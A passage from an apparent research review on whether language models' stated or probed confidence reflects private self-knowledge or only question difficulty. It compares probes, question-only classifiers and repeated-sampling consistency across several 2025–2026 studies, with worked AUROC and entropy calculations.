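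A predictor can also use the question's subject as a shortcut. If a model is weak in history, a predictor that relies on the subject will give a low estimate even to a question about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer. The remaining shortcut is the type of question. LLaMA got 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions right and 40% of those with a numerical answer, so a predictor could improve its estimates a lot by recognizing the format alone.

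Two of these are easy to control, because some datasets label their questions by type and domain. Seo and colleagues removed questions that offer a choice between two answers and split the domains so that the test questions came from subjects absent from the training set. They compared the question-only classifier with a probe, a three-layer network whose input is LLaMA's hidden state at the point where its answer would begin. The arrows show the change from the original dataset to the controlled one.

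| Dataset | Control | Question-only AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.888 → 0.703 | 0.062 → 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | No two-way questions | 0.701 → 0.554 | 0.806 → 0.732 | 0.104 → 0.178 |
| Mintaka | Both | 0.667 → 0.616 | 0.771 → 0.728 | 0.104 → 0.112 |
| Explain | New domains | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.847 → 0.686 | 0.153 → 0.067 |

(Seo and colleagues print differences of 0.122 for the original HotpotQA and 0.085 for the original Mintaka. Both subtractions seem to use a baseline that belongs to HaluEval, so the table uses each dataset's own.)

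The probe's score fell on all four datasets. Its margin over guessing shrank by almost half on ParaRel and by about a quarter on HotpotQA, where the only change was to drop one type of question. The question-only classifier's score fell even more on three of the four datasets but stayed above 0.5 on all of them, so the questions still contain some predictive information that nobody has identified. Part of the drop on new domains may instead occur because a probe trained on films and sport does not transfer to history, even if LLaMA's state contains the same kind of information in both cases.

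### Can one score be subtracted from the other?

Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the probe and the question-only classifier as a measure of the model's self-awareness. The difference grew on three of the four datasets after the controls, and they conclude that probes make more use of model-side information when the questions offer fewer shortcuts. The reasoning depends on this approximation:

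score(both kinds of information) ≈ score(question-side) + score(model-side)

The subtraction works only if the two scores are additive, sBERT's embedding carries the same information about the question as LLaMA's hidden state, and sBERT has so little knowledge that its gaps don't help predict LLaMA's.

AUROCs don't add in this way. Guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so a predictor that scores 0.826 can be improved on by at most 0.174. After the domain control on ParaRel, the question-only predictor scored 0.576, which left room for an improvement of 0.424. The difference could therefore have doubled because there was more room, even if what the probe took from LLaMA did not change.

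A different rule for combining the scores makes the problem concrete. Suppose that the two kinds of evidence are independent, that each follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that the probe combines them as well as possible. Let z be the number of standard deviations that an AUROC corresponds to on a normal curve, so that an AUROC of 0.5 gives z = 0 and one of 0.84 gives z = 1. Then the squares add:

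z(both)² = z(question-side)² + z(model-side)²

On the original ParaRel, z is 1.214 for the probe and 0.939 for the question-only classifier. That leaves 0.77 for the model side, or an AUROC of 0.78 for a predictor using only model-side information. After the domain control, the same calculation gives 0.69. The model-side AUROC goes from 0.75 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, from 0.73 to 0.70 on Mintaka, and from 0.81 to 0.65 on Explain. Under this rule, the model-side contribution fell on all four datasets, while under subtraction it rose on three. The published scores aren't enough to choose between these accounts, since real probes probably meet neither set of assumptions. Under both rules, though, the probe had information that the question-only classifier lacked.

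The choice of metric also matters. Seo and colleagues repeated the analysis with accuracy in place of AUROC and describe the trends as similar, but on HotpotQA the control reduced the difference between probe and classifier from 3.0 percentage points (again using HotpotQA's own baseline) to 0.3. Measured by accuracy, almost none of the model's self-awareness remained after the control, although the same control had increased it when measured by AUROC.

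Seo and colleagues also present their measure as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. A full Shapley value for model-side information would average what it adds to question-side information with what it achieves alone. They use only the first quantity because they cannot isolate LLaMA's model-side information and score it separately. Anything that both kinds of information reveal therefore counts as question-side.

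The assumption about sBERT can fail in both directions. A tiny encoder detects that a question concerns a film director, but it probably encodes little about how famous the director is. Any large model could judge that from the name, so fame is public information, yet the subtraction counts it as LLaMA's self-awareness. Conversely, the classifier learns from the grades that LLaMA is weak in a particular subject, and the subtraction attributes this weakness to the question even though it is specific to LLaMA.

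Seo and colleagues have a suggestive result about what the remainder contains. They told LLaMA to answer in only one word, then averaged the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token. This score has just two fitted settings, the number of candidates and a threshold. On the controlled versions of ParaRel, HotpotQA and Mintaka, it reached AUROCs of 0.731, 0.738 and 0.755, slightly better than the probe in each case, but on Explain it reached only 0.623. Without the one-word instruction, its AUROC on ParaRel was only 0.595, perhaps because models often begin a normal answer by repeating the subject of the question. The score measures how strongly the model leans towards an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If it works as well as a probe with thousands of inputs, much of what remains after removing the shortcuts may be the strength of that leaning.

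### Training on wrong answers

In the experiments of Kapoor and colleagues, the predictor reads the proposed answer along with the question. The listener in their example judges Alice by a spreadsheet of her error rates in each language. Learning the languages would take far more work, but the listener could then catch a mistake in a particular sentence. A fine-tuned predictor might likewise check whether the answer fits the question, or it might ignore the answer and rely on the error rate for the topic.

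Kapoor and colleagues changed the training data by replacing the model's answer to each question with an incorrect option, while keeping the question and the label showing whether the model had originally answered correctly. A question that the model had answered correctly thus appeared with a wrong answer and the label "correct". Because the content of the answer is unrelated to the label in this dataset, the model can learn only which questions it tends to get right. If the usual training taught no more than that, the swap should not make its confidence estimates less accurate.

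The predictor trained on swapped answers did significantly worse than the one trained on the real answers, but about as well as a probe trained on the real answers with the model frozen. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that linking topics to error rates works moderately well but cannot be all that their best predictors do.

Swapping the answers separates judging the answer from judging the question, but it doesn't show how the predictor judges the question. The swapped-answer predictor still runs on the target's own weights, so it could be using signs that the target failed to recall the answer, or just how hard the topic usually is. In another comparison, Kapoor and colleagues removed access to the target's weights by training classifiers on sentence embeddings from sBERT and OpenAI. On the open-ended version of MMLU, where the model gets no answer options, these classifiers did about as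 well as a probe on the frozen activations of LLaMA-2 7B or Mistral 7B. Training through the model's weights with LoRA did much better than either.

This seems to contradict Seo and colleagues, whose probes beat sBERT on every dataset, but the two studies used different probes. Kapoor and colleagues read only the last layer, after the model had answered. Seo and colleagues probed the model before it answered, using whichever layer worked best on held-out data. The last layer is mainly used to pick the next token, so it may be a poor place to look for a sign of knowledge. The match between embeddings and the frozen probe is therefore better evidence that this probe was weak than that LLaMA's state contains nothing private.

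### Question, answer letter, full response

Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributed by comparing three versions of their predictor. One received the question and the target model's full response, another received the question and the letter of the option the target had chosen, and the third received only the question. They made this comparison for specific predictors, each trained on one target's record, and for the generalized predictor, trained on the records of eight. The table shows accuracy on MMLU. The question-only figures are approximate because they come from the gains that Xiao and colleagues describe.

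| Input | Specific predictors | Generalized predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | about 70% | about 72% |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| Question and full response | 80.7% | 82.9% |

Adding the letter lets a predictor check the answer against its own knowledge. If it has learned that the right option is C, it can tell that "B" is wrong. The generalized predictor gained about seven points from the letter and the specific ones about four, so checking an answer seems to improve with examples from other models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from the full response to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4". Phrasing is probably only part of the explanation, because many of the responses to mathematical questions ran past 1,000 tokens and included working. A predictor can detect an algebra mistake in the working, which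 has little to do with how sure the response sounds.

Even with only the question as input, the generalized predictor was about two points more accurate than the specific ones. Other models' records could help only if models tend to struggle with the same questions. The MMLU results suggest that they do, since the eight models' accuracies had a standard deviation below five points in ten of the 57 subjects.

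Xiao and colleagues describe the question-only result as 22 points above random, but a rule that always predicts success would also beat random guessing. Their AUROCs are a better guide. For the pairs of models whose AUROCs they report, the trained predictors scored between 0.70 and 0.76 with the question alone and between 0.775 and 0.875 with the full response. For example, Llama3.1-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.728 before seeing its answer and 0.775 after.

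Unlike sBERT, these question-only predictors are large language models that can draw on their own knowledge and its gaps. Their scores of 0.70 to 0.76 therefore measure what a knowledgeable outsider can infer, which is more than the question's wording reveals.

### Fame and shared difficulty in untuned models

The predictors discussed so far use either a classifier's output or the probability of a yes/no token, and all were trained on graded answers. Verbalized confidence from models without such training can also draw on features of the question, most obviously the fame of its subject. Famous people and works appear more often in training text, and models know more about them, so fame helps predict accuracy, but it is a poor guide to whether a model knows one specific fact.

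*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared two predictors of a model's confidence: the fame of the question's subject and whether the model had answered the question correctly before. The study used 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions built from an online database, and measured fame by each subject's Wikipedia page views. Half of the questions were about the most viewed subjects and half about the least viewed. Models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For most of the models, Jeripity Venkata also had a record of whether they had answered each question correctly earlier.

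Fame and confidence correlated at 0.305 over all the questions, because models tended to say 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, with no finer gradation within either group. Among the obscure subjects, page views and confidence were essentially uncorrelated (−0.005), while confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the fact before (a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variance). Over all the questions, Claude's confidence correlated about equally with fame (0.384) and knowledge (0.387). GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with fame (0.312) than with knowledge (0.211), as did Gemini's (0.234 against 0.132).

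Jeripity Venkata takes the 0.134 as weak but genuine introspective access, but there are reasons to be more cautious. Picking only the least viewed subjects removes most of the variation in fame, so fame could predict little within that group. The models also gave their ratings with a document in front of them that contradicted the true answer, so the ratings partly measure trust in the document. Most importantly, some obscure facts are better known than others. If every model knows that a certain little-read poet was Irish, confidence and past success will both be high on that question even if no model consults its own state.

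Testing that explanation requires giving many models the same questions. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) did this with 20 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using six benchmarks. Before each model tried a question, they asked it to say yes or no to whether it would be able to answer. One benchmark was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with the passages removed so that the models had to rely on memory. Pareto AI, where Moran and Whiting both work, had earlier published a version of the claim in their title based on 19 models and one benchmark.

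Simple agreement between yes/no answers would be misleading, because two models could rank the questions identically and still disagree on half of them if one answers yes more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that each model has a hidden continuous signal for every question and answers yes when the signal passes that model's own threshold. They used the pattern of agreements to estimate how strongly the hidden signals correlate. On SQuAD, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation between models, and the models differed mainly in where they set their thresholds. Three or four factors were needed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on legal questions. The method's assumptions did not hold on mathematics and code, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory. "One shared sense of difficulty" is therefore a fair summary for factual recall but an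 overstatement for the other tasks.

Moran and Whiting also tested whether differences in confidence between models match differences in ability. If confidence reflects a model's own ability, a model that says it can answer a question should succeed more often than one that says it can't. The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037 on SQuAD, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it vanished for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. A set of competition-style mathematics problems was the exception (0.072). Some models with reasoning training solved these problems while answering the question about their confidence, and the effect came almost entirely from comparing them with models that did not. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, since the model is reporting the result of an attempt. It may still be the most useful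 kind of confidence for a user deciding whether to rely on the answer.

Their most direct comparison pits three predictors of correctness against each other. One is a simple classifier that uses only surface features of the question's text, such as its length and the density of digits. Another is the model's own confidence, measured as the share of yes answers over 20 attempts. The last is the consensus, the average yes/no judgement of all the models. The AUROCs were:

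| Benchmark | Target model | Question text | Own confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD without passages | GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD without passages | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.536 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.662 | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.564 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
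| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus predicted a model's correctness better than the model's own confidence did in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they tied. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it sounds, because averaging over many models cancels noise that remains in any one model's answers. The models also had no confidence training, and a yes-or-no answer omits any finer degrees of confidence they might have.

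The two SQuAD rows are the most informative. Surface features of the question were close to useless there, while GPT-4o's own confidence and the consensus both did well. Word and digit counts don't capture what the models have in common on factual recall. The models may share a finer estimate of which facts are obscure, or they may lack the same facts, with each model's confidence reflecting its own gaps. Either explanation would make GPT-4o's confidence about as informative as a vote among the other models.

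## Probes of internal states

Probes help tell whether models share a sense of difficulty or share gaps in knowledge, because researchers can keep the questions and grades fixed and change only the network whose state the classifier reads. Ashuach and colleagues used this design to search for privileged knowledge.

### One set of grades, several networks

They graded the answers of three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on five datasets. TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual recall. HotpotQA normally comes with documents to reason over, but here the models had to answer from memory. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM1K contains grade-school arithmetic problems.

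Ashuach and colleagues then recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before it began to answer. For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict its grades from its own state, from the states of the other two models, and from the state of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model of similar size that doesn't generate answers. All the probes for a target learned from the same grades, so any of them could learn that Llama, for example, is weak in opera. The researchers define the premium gap as the AUROC of the probe on the target's own state minus that of the best other probe.

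On the full test sets, the self-probes had little or no advantage over the outside probes. In the factual datasets, they did slightly better than the embedding model's probes and about as well as the probes on other models' states. Only Gemma's self-probe beat every outside probe, by about 0.02. Gemma's state was usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage probably came from a richer representation of the question. In mathematics, even the embedding model matched the self-probes. Taken alone, these results agree with the null result of Xiao and colleagues.

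Much of the signal comes from the names in the question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its named entities and nouns and trained new probes on the target's state after it read only those. These probes kept 75.0% of the original margin over guessing on TriviaQA, 73.5% on HotpotQA and 53.7% on Mintaka. They also kept 75.6% on MATH, where a word such as "eigenvalue" reveals the topic, but fell to chance on GSM1K. Familiarity with a name could be public or private, since some names are obscure to almost every model and others are unfamiliar to only one.

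### Questions that split two models

Pairs of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. This agreement can make privileged knowledge hard to detect, since a trace of failed recall in Gemma's state also predicts Llama's failure if the two usually fail together.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested their probes on the disagreement subset, which contains only the questions that one of a pair of models gets right and the other gets wrong. The thousand questions from the calibration example illustrate how this removes difficulty as a clue. Suppose that models A and B each get 90% of the 500 easy questions right and 30% of the 500 hard ones, and that their successes are independent within each group. They disagree on an easy question with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and on a hard one with probability 2 ×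 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The subset then has 90 easy questions and 210 hard ones, or 300 in all.

| | A right, B wrong | A wrong, B right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 | 45 |
| Hard questions | 105 | 105 |

Easy questions are as common among A's failures in this subset as among its successes. A score that rates every easy question above every hard one therefore has no value for predicting A:

AUROC = (45 × 105 + 0.5 × (45 × 45 + 105 × 105)) / (150 × 150) = 0.5

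The same score had an AUROC of 0.8125 on all thousand questions. The two models also agree on 700 of these questions, even though the only thing they have in common is which questions are hard, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that models share knowledge.

On the real disagreement subsets, the self-probes beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and all nine differences were statistically significant. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

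share of gap closed = (self − best outside) / (1 − best outside)

If the best outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe has one of 0.525, the share is 5%, but the difference is only 0.025.

To check whether the result holds for larger models, Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen-3-32B, both as a target and as another outside source for the three smaller models. The table shows the premium gap in AUROC in this version, averaged over layers, on the full test set and on the disagreement subset.

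| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 → +0.023 | +0.018 → +0.034 | +0.021 → +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 → +0.032 | 0.000 → +0.018 | −0.012 → +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 → +0.016 | −0.010 → +0.015 | −0.007 → +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → +0.022 | −0.006 → +0.015 |

The larger model had a significant self-advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. When the larger model's state was available as an outside source, the advantages of Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B on Mintaka remained positive but were no longer significant. The significance tests probably understate the uncertainty, because they compare scores across ten folds of the data whose training sets overlap.

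The factual advantage was about zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and kept growing towards the output. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the private signal reflects memory retrieval, which builds up as the network processes the question.

There was no self-advantage in mathematics. On MATH, the outside probes were ahead by 0.004 to 0.011 on the disagreement subset, and on GSM1K they were ahead at most depths, although its subsets contain only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure determines its difficulty and that any model can read that structure. The timing of the measurement may also matter, because a model can have retrieved a fact by the end of the question, but an algebra mistake happens hundreds of tokens later and can't be recorded in the earlier state.

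### What the disagreement subset can prove

Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on all the questions and used the disagreement subset only for testing. Training on the subset would have spoiled the comparison, because on those questions A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe that could detect from B's state whether B knows the answer could then predict perfectly whether A is right by reversing the signal.

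Training on the full set has its own cost, however. Most training questions teach the outside probe that B's success goes together with A's, and on the subset that lesson is always wrong. Take an extreme case in the example above, in which a probe on B's state has learned to detect whether B will be right, and nothing else. Its AUROC for predicting A is 0.69 on all thousand questions and 0 on the 300 disagreements. A probe on A's state that has learned only difficulty scores 0.5 on the disagreements, so it wins by a wide margin without any private information about A. (A probe that could read the difficulty perfectly would have no use for B's success in this example. Real probes read difficulty imperfectly, and real models share gaps, so B's success remains a useful clue in training.)

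An outside probe can have this handicap only if B's state contains information specific to B. A positive premium gap is therefore still evidence that some model, though not necessarily the target, has privileged knowledge. If B had private information and A had none, the gap would be positive for both targets. The probe on B's state would predict B better than the probe on A's state would, but because of the handicap it would predict A worse.

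The same problem affects Ashuach and colleagues' reply to an objection about distribution shift. The objection is that questions one model gets right and the other gets wrong lie near the edge of what each model knows, and might produce unusual states that happen to favor self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty would hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more than the self-probes. This is a good reply to the claim that the questions are merely harder. But on every question in the subset, the outside model's result is the opposite of the one being predicted, so one would expect the outside probes to lose more.

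The absolute scores, which can be calculated from the published gaps and percentages, are more informative because difficulty alone gives 0.5 in the example. The self-probes of the three smaller models scored about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets, but only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreement subsets (0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer). In several of the nine combinations, the self-probe was close to guessing and outscored the best outside probe because that probe scored 0.5 or lower. Ashuach and colleagues consider low scores natural for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.

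Even the AUROCs well above 0.5 are hard to interpret. If A gets 90% of the easy questions right and B only 80%, while both get 30% of the hard ones, the difficulty score predicts whether A is right on the questions where they disagree with an AUROC of 0.59. A's wrong answers on these questions include fewer easy ones than its right answers do, and a probe can learn this difference from the grades alone. The factual results therefore support a real but weak private signal, at least in some of these models.

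### Recalling something false

A private signal that depends on memory retrieval may still not track whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near the word "Chicago" can use this association to answer correctly that he lived there, but also to answer wrongly that he was born there. If the model has learned nothing about a person, it has to make up a birthplace, and its hidden state looks different.

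They tested this on 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of attention from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, since the answer then depended heavily on what the model had stored about the person, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

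Associated errors resembled correct answers throughout the network. The name's hidden state was about as large as it was for correct answers, as much information flowed from it to the end of the prompt, and the final states of the two groups overlapped. The states of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to tell correct answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of correct answers and errors, and also tried two simple scores. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

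| Signal | Correct against associated errors | Correct against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral-7B gave similar results, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the final-token probe. The difference is large partly because of the sorting. Unassociated errors are by definition those in which the name has less influence, and some of the probes detect that influence. Cheang and colleagues point out that associated errors also behaved like correct answers under interventions on the name's state and on the final token, which they didn't use for sorting. Their best probe still separated associated errors from correct answers somewhat better than chance.

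Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors, so a probe can have a good overall AUROC while missing most of them. They are more common on subjects that people ask about more often. For the least-known people, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the best-known people, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so about 29% of the errors came from false associations.

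Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong, which makes their study more relevant to confidence training. When they trained it on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers, the model refused 82% of new unassociated cases but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated cases. Fine-tuning could teach the model to act on failed recall but not, to any useful degree, to detect a false belief. However, refusal is a yes-or-no decision, and they did not test verbalized confidence.

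This is compatible with the results of Ashuach and colleagues. Models differ in whether they successfully recall a given fact, which would give a self-probe an advantage on factual questions. The same signal misleads the self-probe when its model has firmly recalled a falsehood, which may be one reason the scores on the disagreement subset were so low. On this reading, the private information in a model's state is mostly how firm its answer is.

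### Signals from the question and from the answer

After a model answers, its state also contains information from the answer's text. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how probes use the two sources, testing twelve models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four factual datasets. Their probes read the state at the answer's tokens, so they predict correctness after the model answers, while those of Ashuach and colleagues predict it before.

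For each answer, Luo and colleagues blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and ran the probe again. They classed the case as question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and as answer-anchored if it did not. The probe's output changed a great deal for some answers and hardly changed for others. Blocking randomly chosen question words had almost no effect.

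They confirmed the division with two other interventions. When they replaced the question's subject with one from another question, the probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. When they deleted the question and had the model read only its own answer, the predictions in answer-anchored cases barely changed. In those cases, the probe seems to classify the answer as a free-standing statement.

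The models were more accurate in question-anchored cases, which also involved better-known subjects, while obscure subjects more often led to answer-anchored cases. Luo and colleagues infer that a model that has stored the relevant fact relies on information flowing from the question to the answer, and that the signal otherwise comes from patterns in the answer itself. Their sorting rule could produce some of this pattern. If blocking the question tends to push the probe towards "wrong", its verdict won't change on answers it already judged wrong, and the rule will class them as answer-anchored. The answer-anchored group would then have low accuracy whatever the source of the signal.

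The two kinds of signal differ in how likely they are to be private to the model. The answer's text is public, and another model reading "It is Columbia, a hub for government" could judge its plausibility about as well as the model that wrote it. The question-anchored signal is more likely to be private, since it depends on what this model retrieved about South Carolina. But Cheang and colleagues found that the same flow from subject to answer also carries false associations, and Luo and colleagues did not compare their probes with probes on another model's state. Their results show where a probe gets its signal, but not whether another model could get it too.

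### From the probe to the stated number

Researchers train a probe to find whatever in a model's activations predicts correctness, but a fine-tuned model may not use that pattern when it states its confidence. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, probes on Llama-3-8B reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.89, while P(True) from the same model, without confidence training, reached only 0.50 to 0.56. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes also beat verbalized confidence in three subject areas. According to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), stated confidence in the models it covers works as a coarse check on whether the output looks plausible, even when the model's internal state clearly shows that an earlier step went wrong.

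In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts (a correlation of 0.80), and the other predicted the confidence it would state. The probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This does not establish that the mechanisms are separate, because activations along different directions can rise and fall together, so the two probes could still make similar predictions. A different measure of direction gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response.

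Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They added a vector for high or low stated confidence to Mistral-7B's activations while it rated its chances on TriviaQA questions. The questions and the model's stored facts stayed the same, but its average stated confidence moved from 56% without the vector up to 95% or down to 35%, depending on the vector's strength and sign.

None of these models had been trained to express confidence, and such training could connect the two signals. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares the activations behind confidence tokens before and after this kind of training. It concludes that a weak signal was already present and that training mainly improved its late-stage translation into words. This account is the most favorable to honest self-report, but it rests on comparing activation patterns, and the existing signal could itself represent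 the question's difficulty rather than the model's knowledge.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in text before answering. The probe predicted whether an answer would be correct from the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, against 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. The researchers then sampled responses from the model, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. The fine-tuned model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and an average of 0.113 across three other factual datasets, compared with 0.542 for the original model on those three.

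Xi and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the probe's scores, one on the share of sampled answers that matched the given answer, and one on the model's original overconfident numbers. Each copy's stated confidence ended up closest to the labels it was trained on. Where the original confidence exceeded the probe's score by the most, the copy trained on probe scores stayed within 0.16 of the probe on average, while the copy trained on the original numbers was 0.59 away. The choice of label can thus determine which signal the stated confidence tracks, and calibration alone won't show which signal that is.

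A comparison with accuracy labels gives some support to the idea that training draws on the model's state. Xi and colleagues labeled the same responses with the model's measured accuracy on each question, much as Lin and colleagues had done by sub-task. On the training questions, measured accuracy was closer to the model's true accuracy than the probe's score was, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other datasets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores on new questions because they reflect what the state contains, while measured accuracy includes variation that isn't reflected in the state and that the model can only memorize.

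However, the state mostly contains information about the question. Among several answers to one question, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.65. Labeling every response to a question with the average of the probe's scores improved the ECE on the other datasets to 0.099. A score that describes the question rather than the particular answer could reflect either the model's knowledge of the subject or the question's general difficulty. Xi and colleagues did not train a probe on a different model's state, so their results can't separate the two. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of the model on scores from its own state and another on scores from a peer's, then compare the copies on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly.

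Confidence from either source would miss errors that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues also gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence was 0.67, and the fine-tuned models' stated confidence was also high.

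## Stated confidence against repeated sampling

The results on false associations suggest that when a model picks the same wrong option every time it sees a question, its internal state may look much as it does when the model is right. Sampling many answers to the same question measures more directly how strongly the model favors one of them. Researchers can then check whether a fine-tuned confidence score tracks the strength of that preference or the model's accuracy. Questions on which the model strongly favors a wrong answer best distinguish the two.

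### Output consistency

For multiple-choice questions, Yax and colleagues define output consistency as one minus the normalized entropy of the probabilities p₁ to p_M that the model gives to the M options:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log M, when all M options are equally likely. Consistency therefore runs from 0, when the model guesses blindly, to 1, when it always picks the same option. The model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option.

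Suppose a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Then:

H = −(0.94 × ln 0.94 + 3 × 0.02 × ln 0.02) = 0.058 + 0.235 = 0.293

consistency = 1 − 0.293 / 1.386 = 0.79

This calculation doesn't use the answer key. The model's accuracy is 0.94 if the first option is correct and 0.02 if one of the other three is, but its consistency is 0.79 either way. The table compares four such cases.

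| Probability of the correct option (accuracy) | Probabilities of the other options | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.48 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.79 |

Accuracy falls from row to row, while consistency falls to 0 and then returns to where it started.

With multiple choice, a researcher can read these probabilities from the model directly. For open-ended questions one has to sample answers and group those that mean the same thing. Some studies then compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy, and others take the share of samples in the largest group. (Intrinsic confidence, which faithfulness research uses, is a close relative: it starts from one given answer and counts the samples that don't contradict it.)

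Models often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. More consistent answers tended to be correct more often in every condition, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. A few of the answer keys may contain mistakes, but probably not enough to change these findings.

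Ding also compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini, which had no confidence training, on 50 GPQA questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with consistency, 0.21 with verbalized confidence and 0.19 with P(True). With so few questions, the differences are well within sampling error.

### What training on accuracy taught ten models

Yax and colleagues asked whether a model learns to report its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question when the training labels are its accuracy. They used ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and questions from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam dataset MedMCQA, and a set of arithmetic problems they generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each came in versions with four and ten options, making five datasets. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

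Each label was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. When that model was confidently wrong, the label was near 0, so training penalized a high estimate. The predictor was an adapted copy of the model that used a linear probe on its final layer to estimate accuracy before answering. Yax and colleagues held out whole categories for testing, such as philosophy and history in MMLU-Pro or ophthalmology in MedMCQA. They repeated the training five times for each model and dataset.

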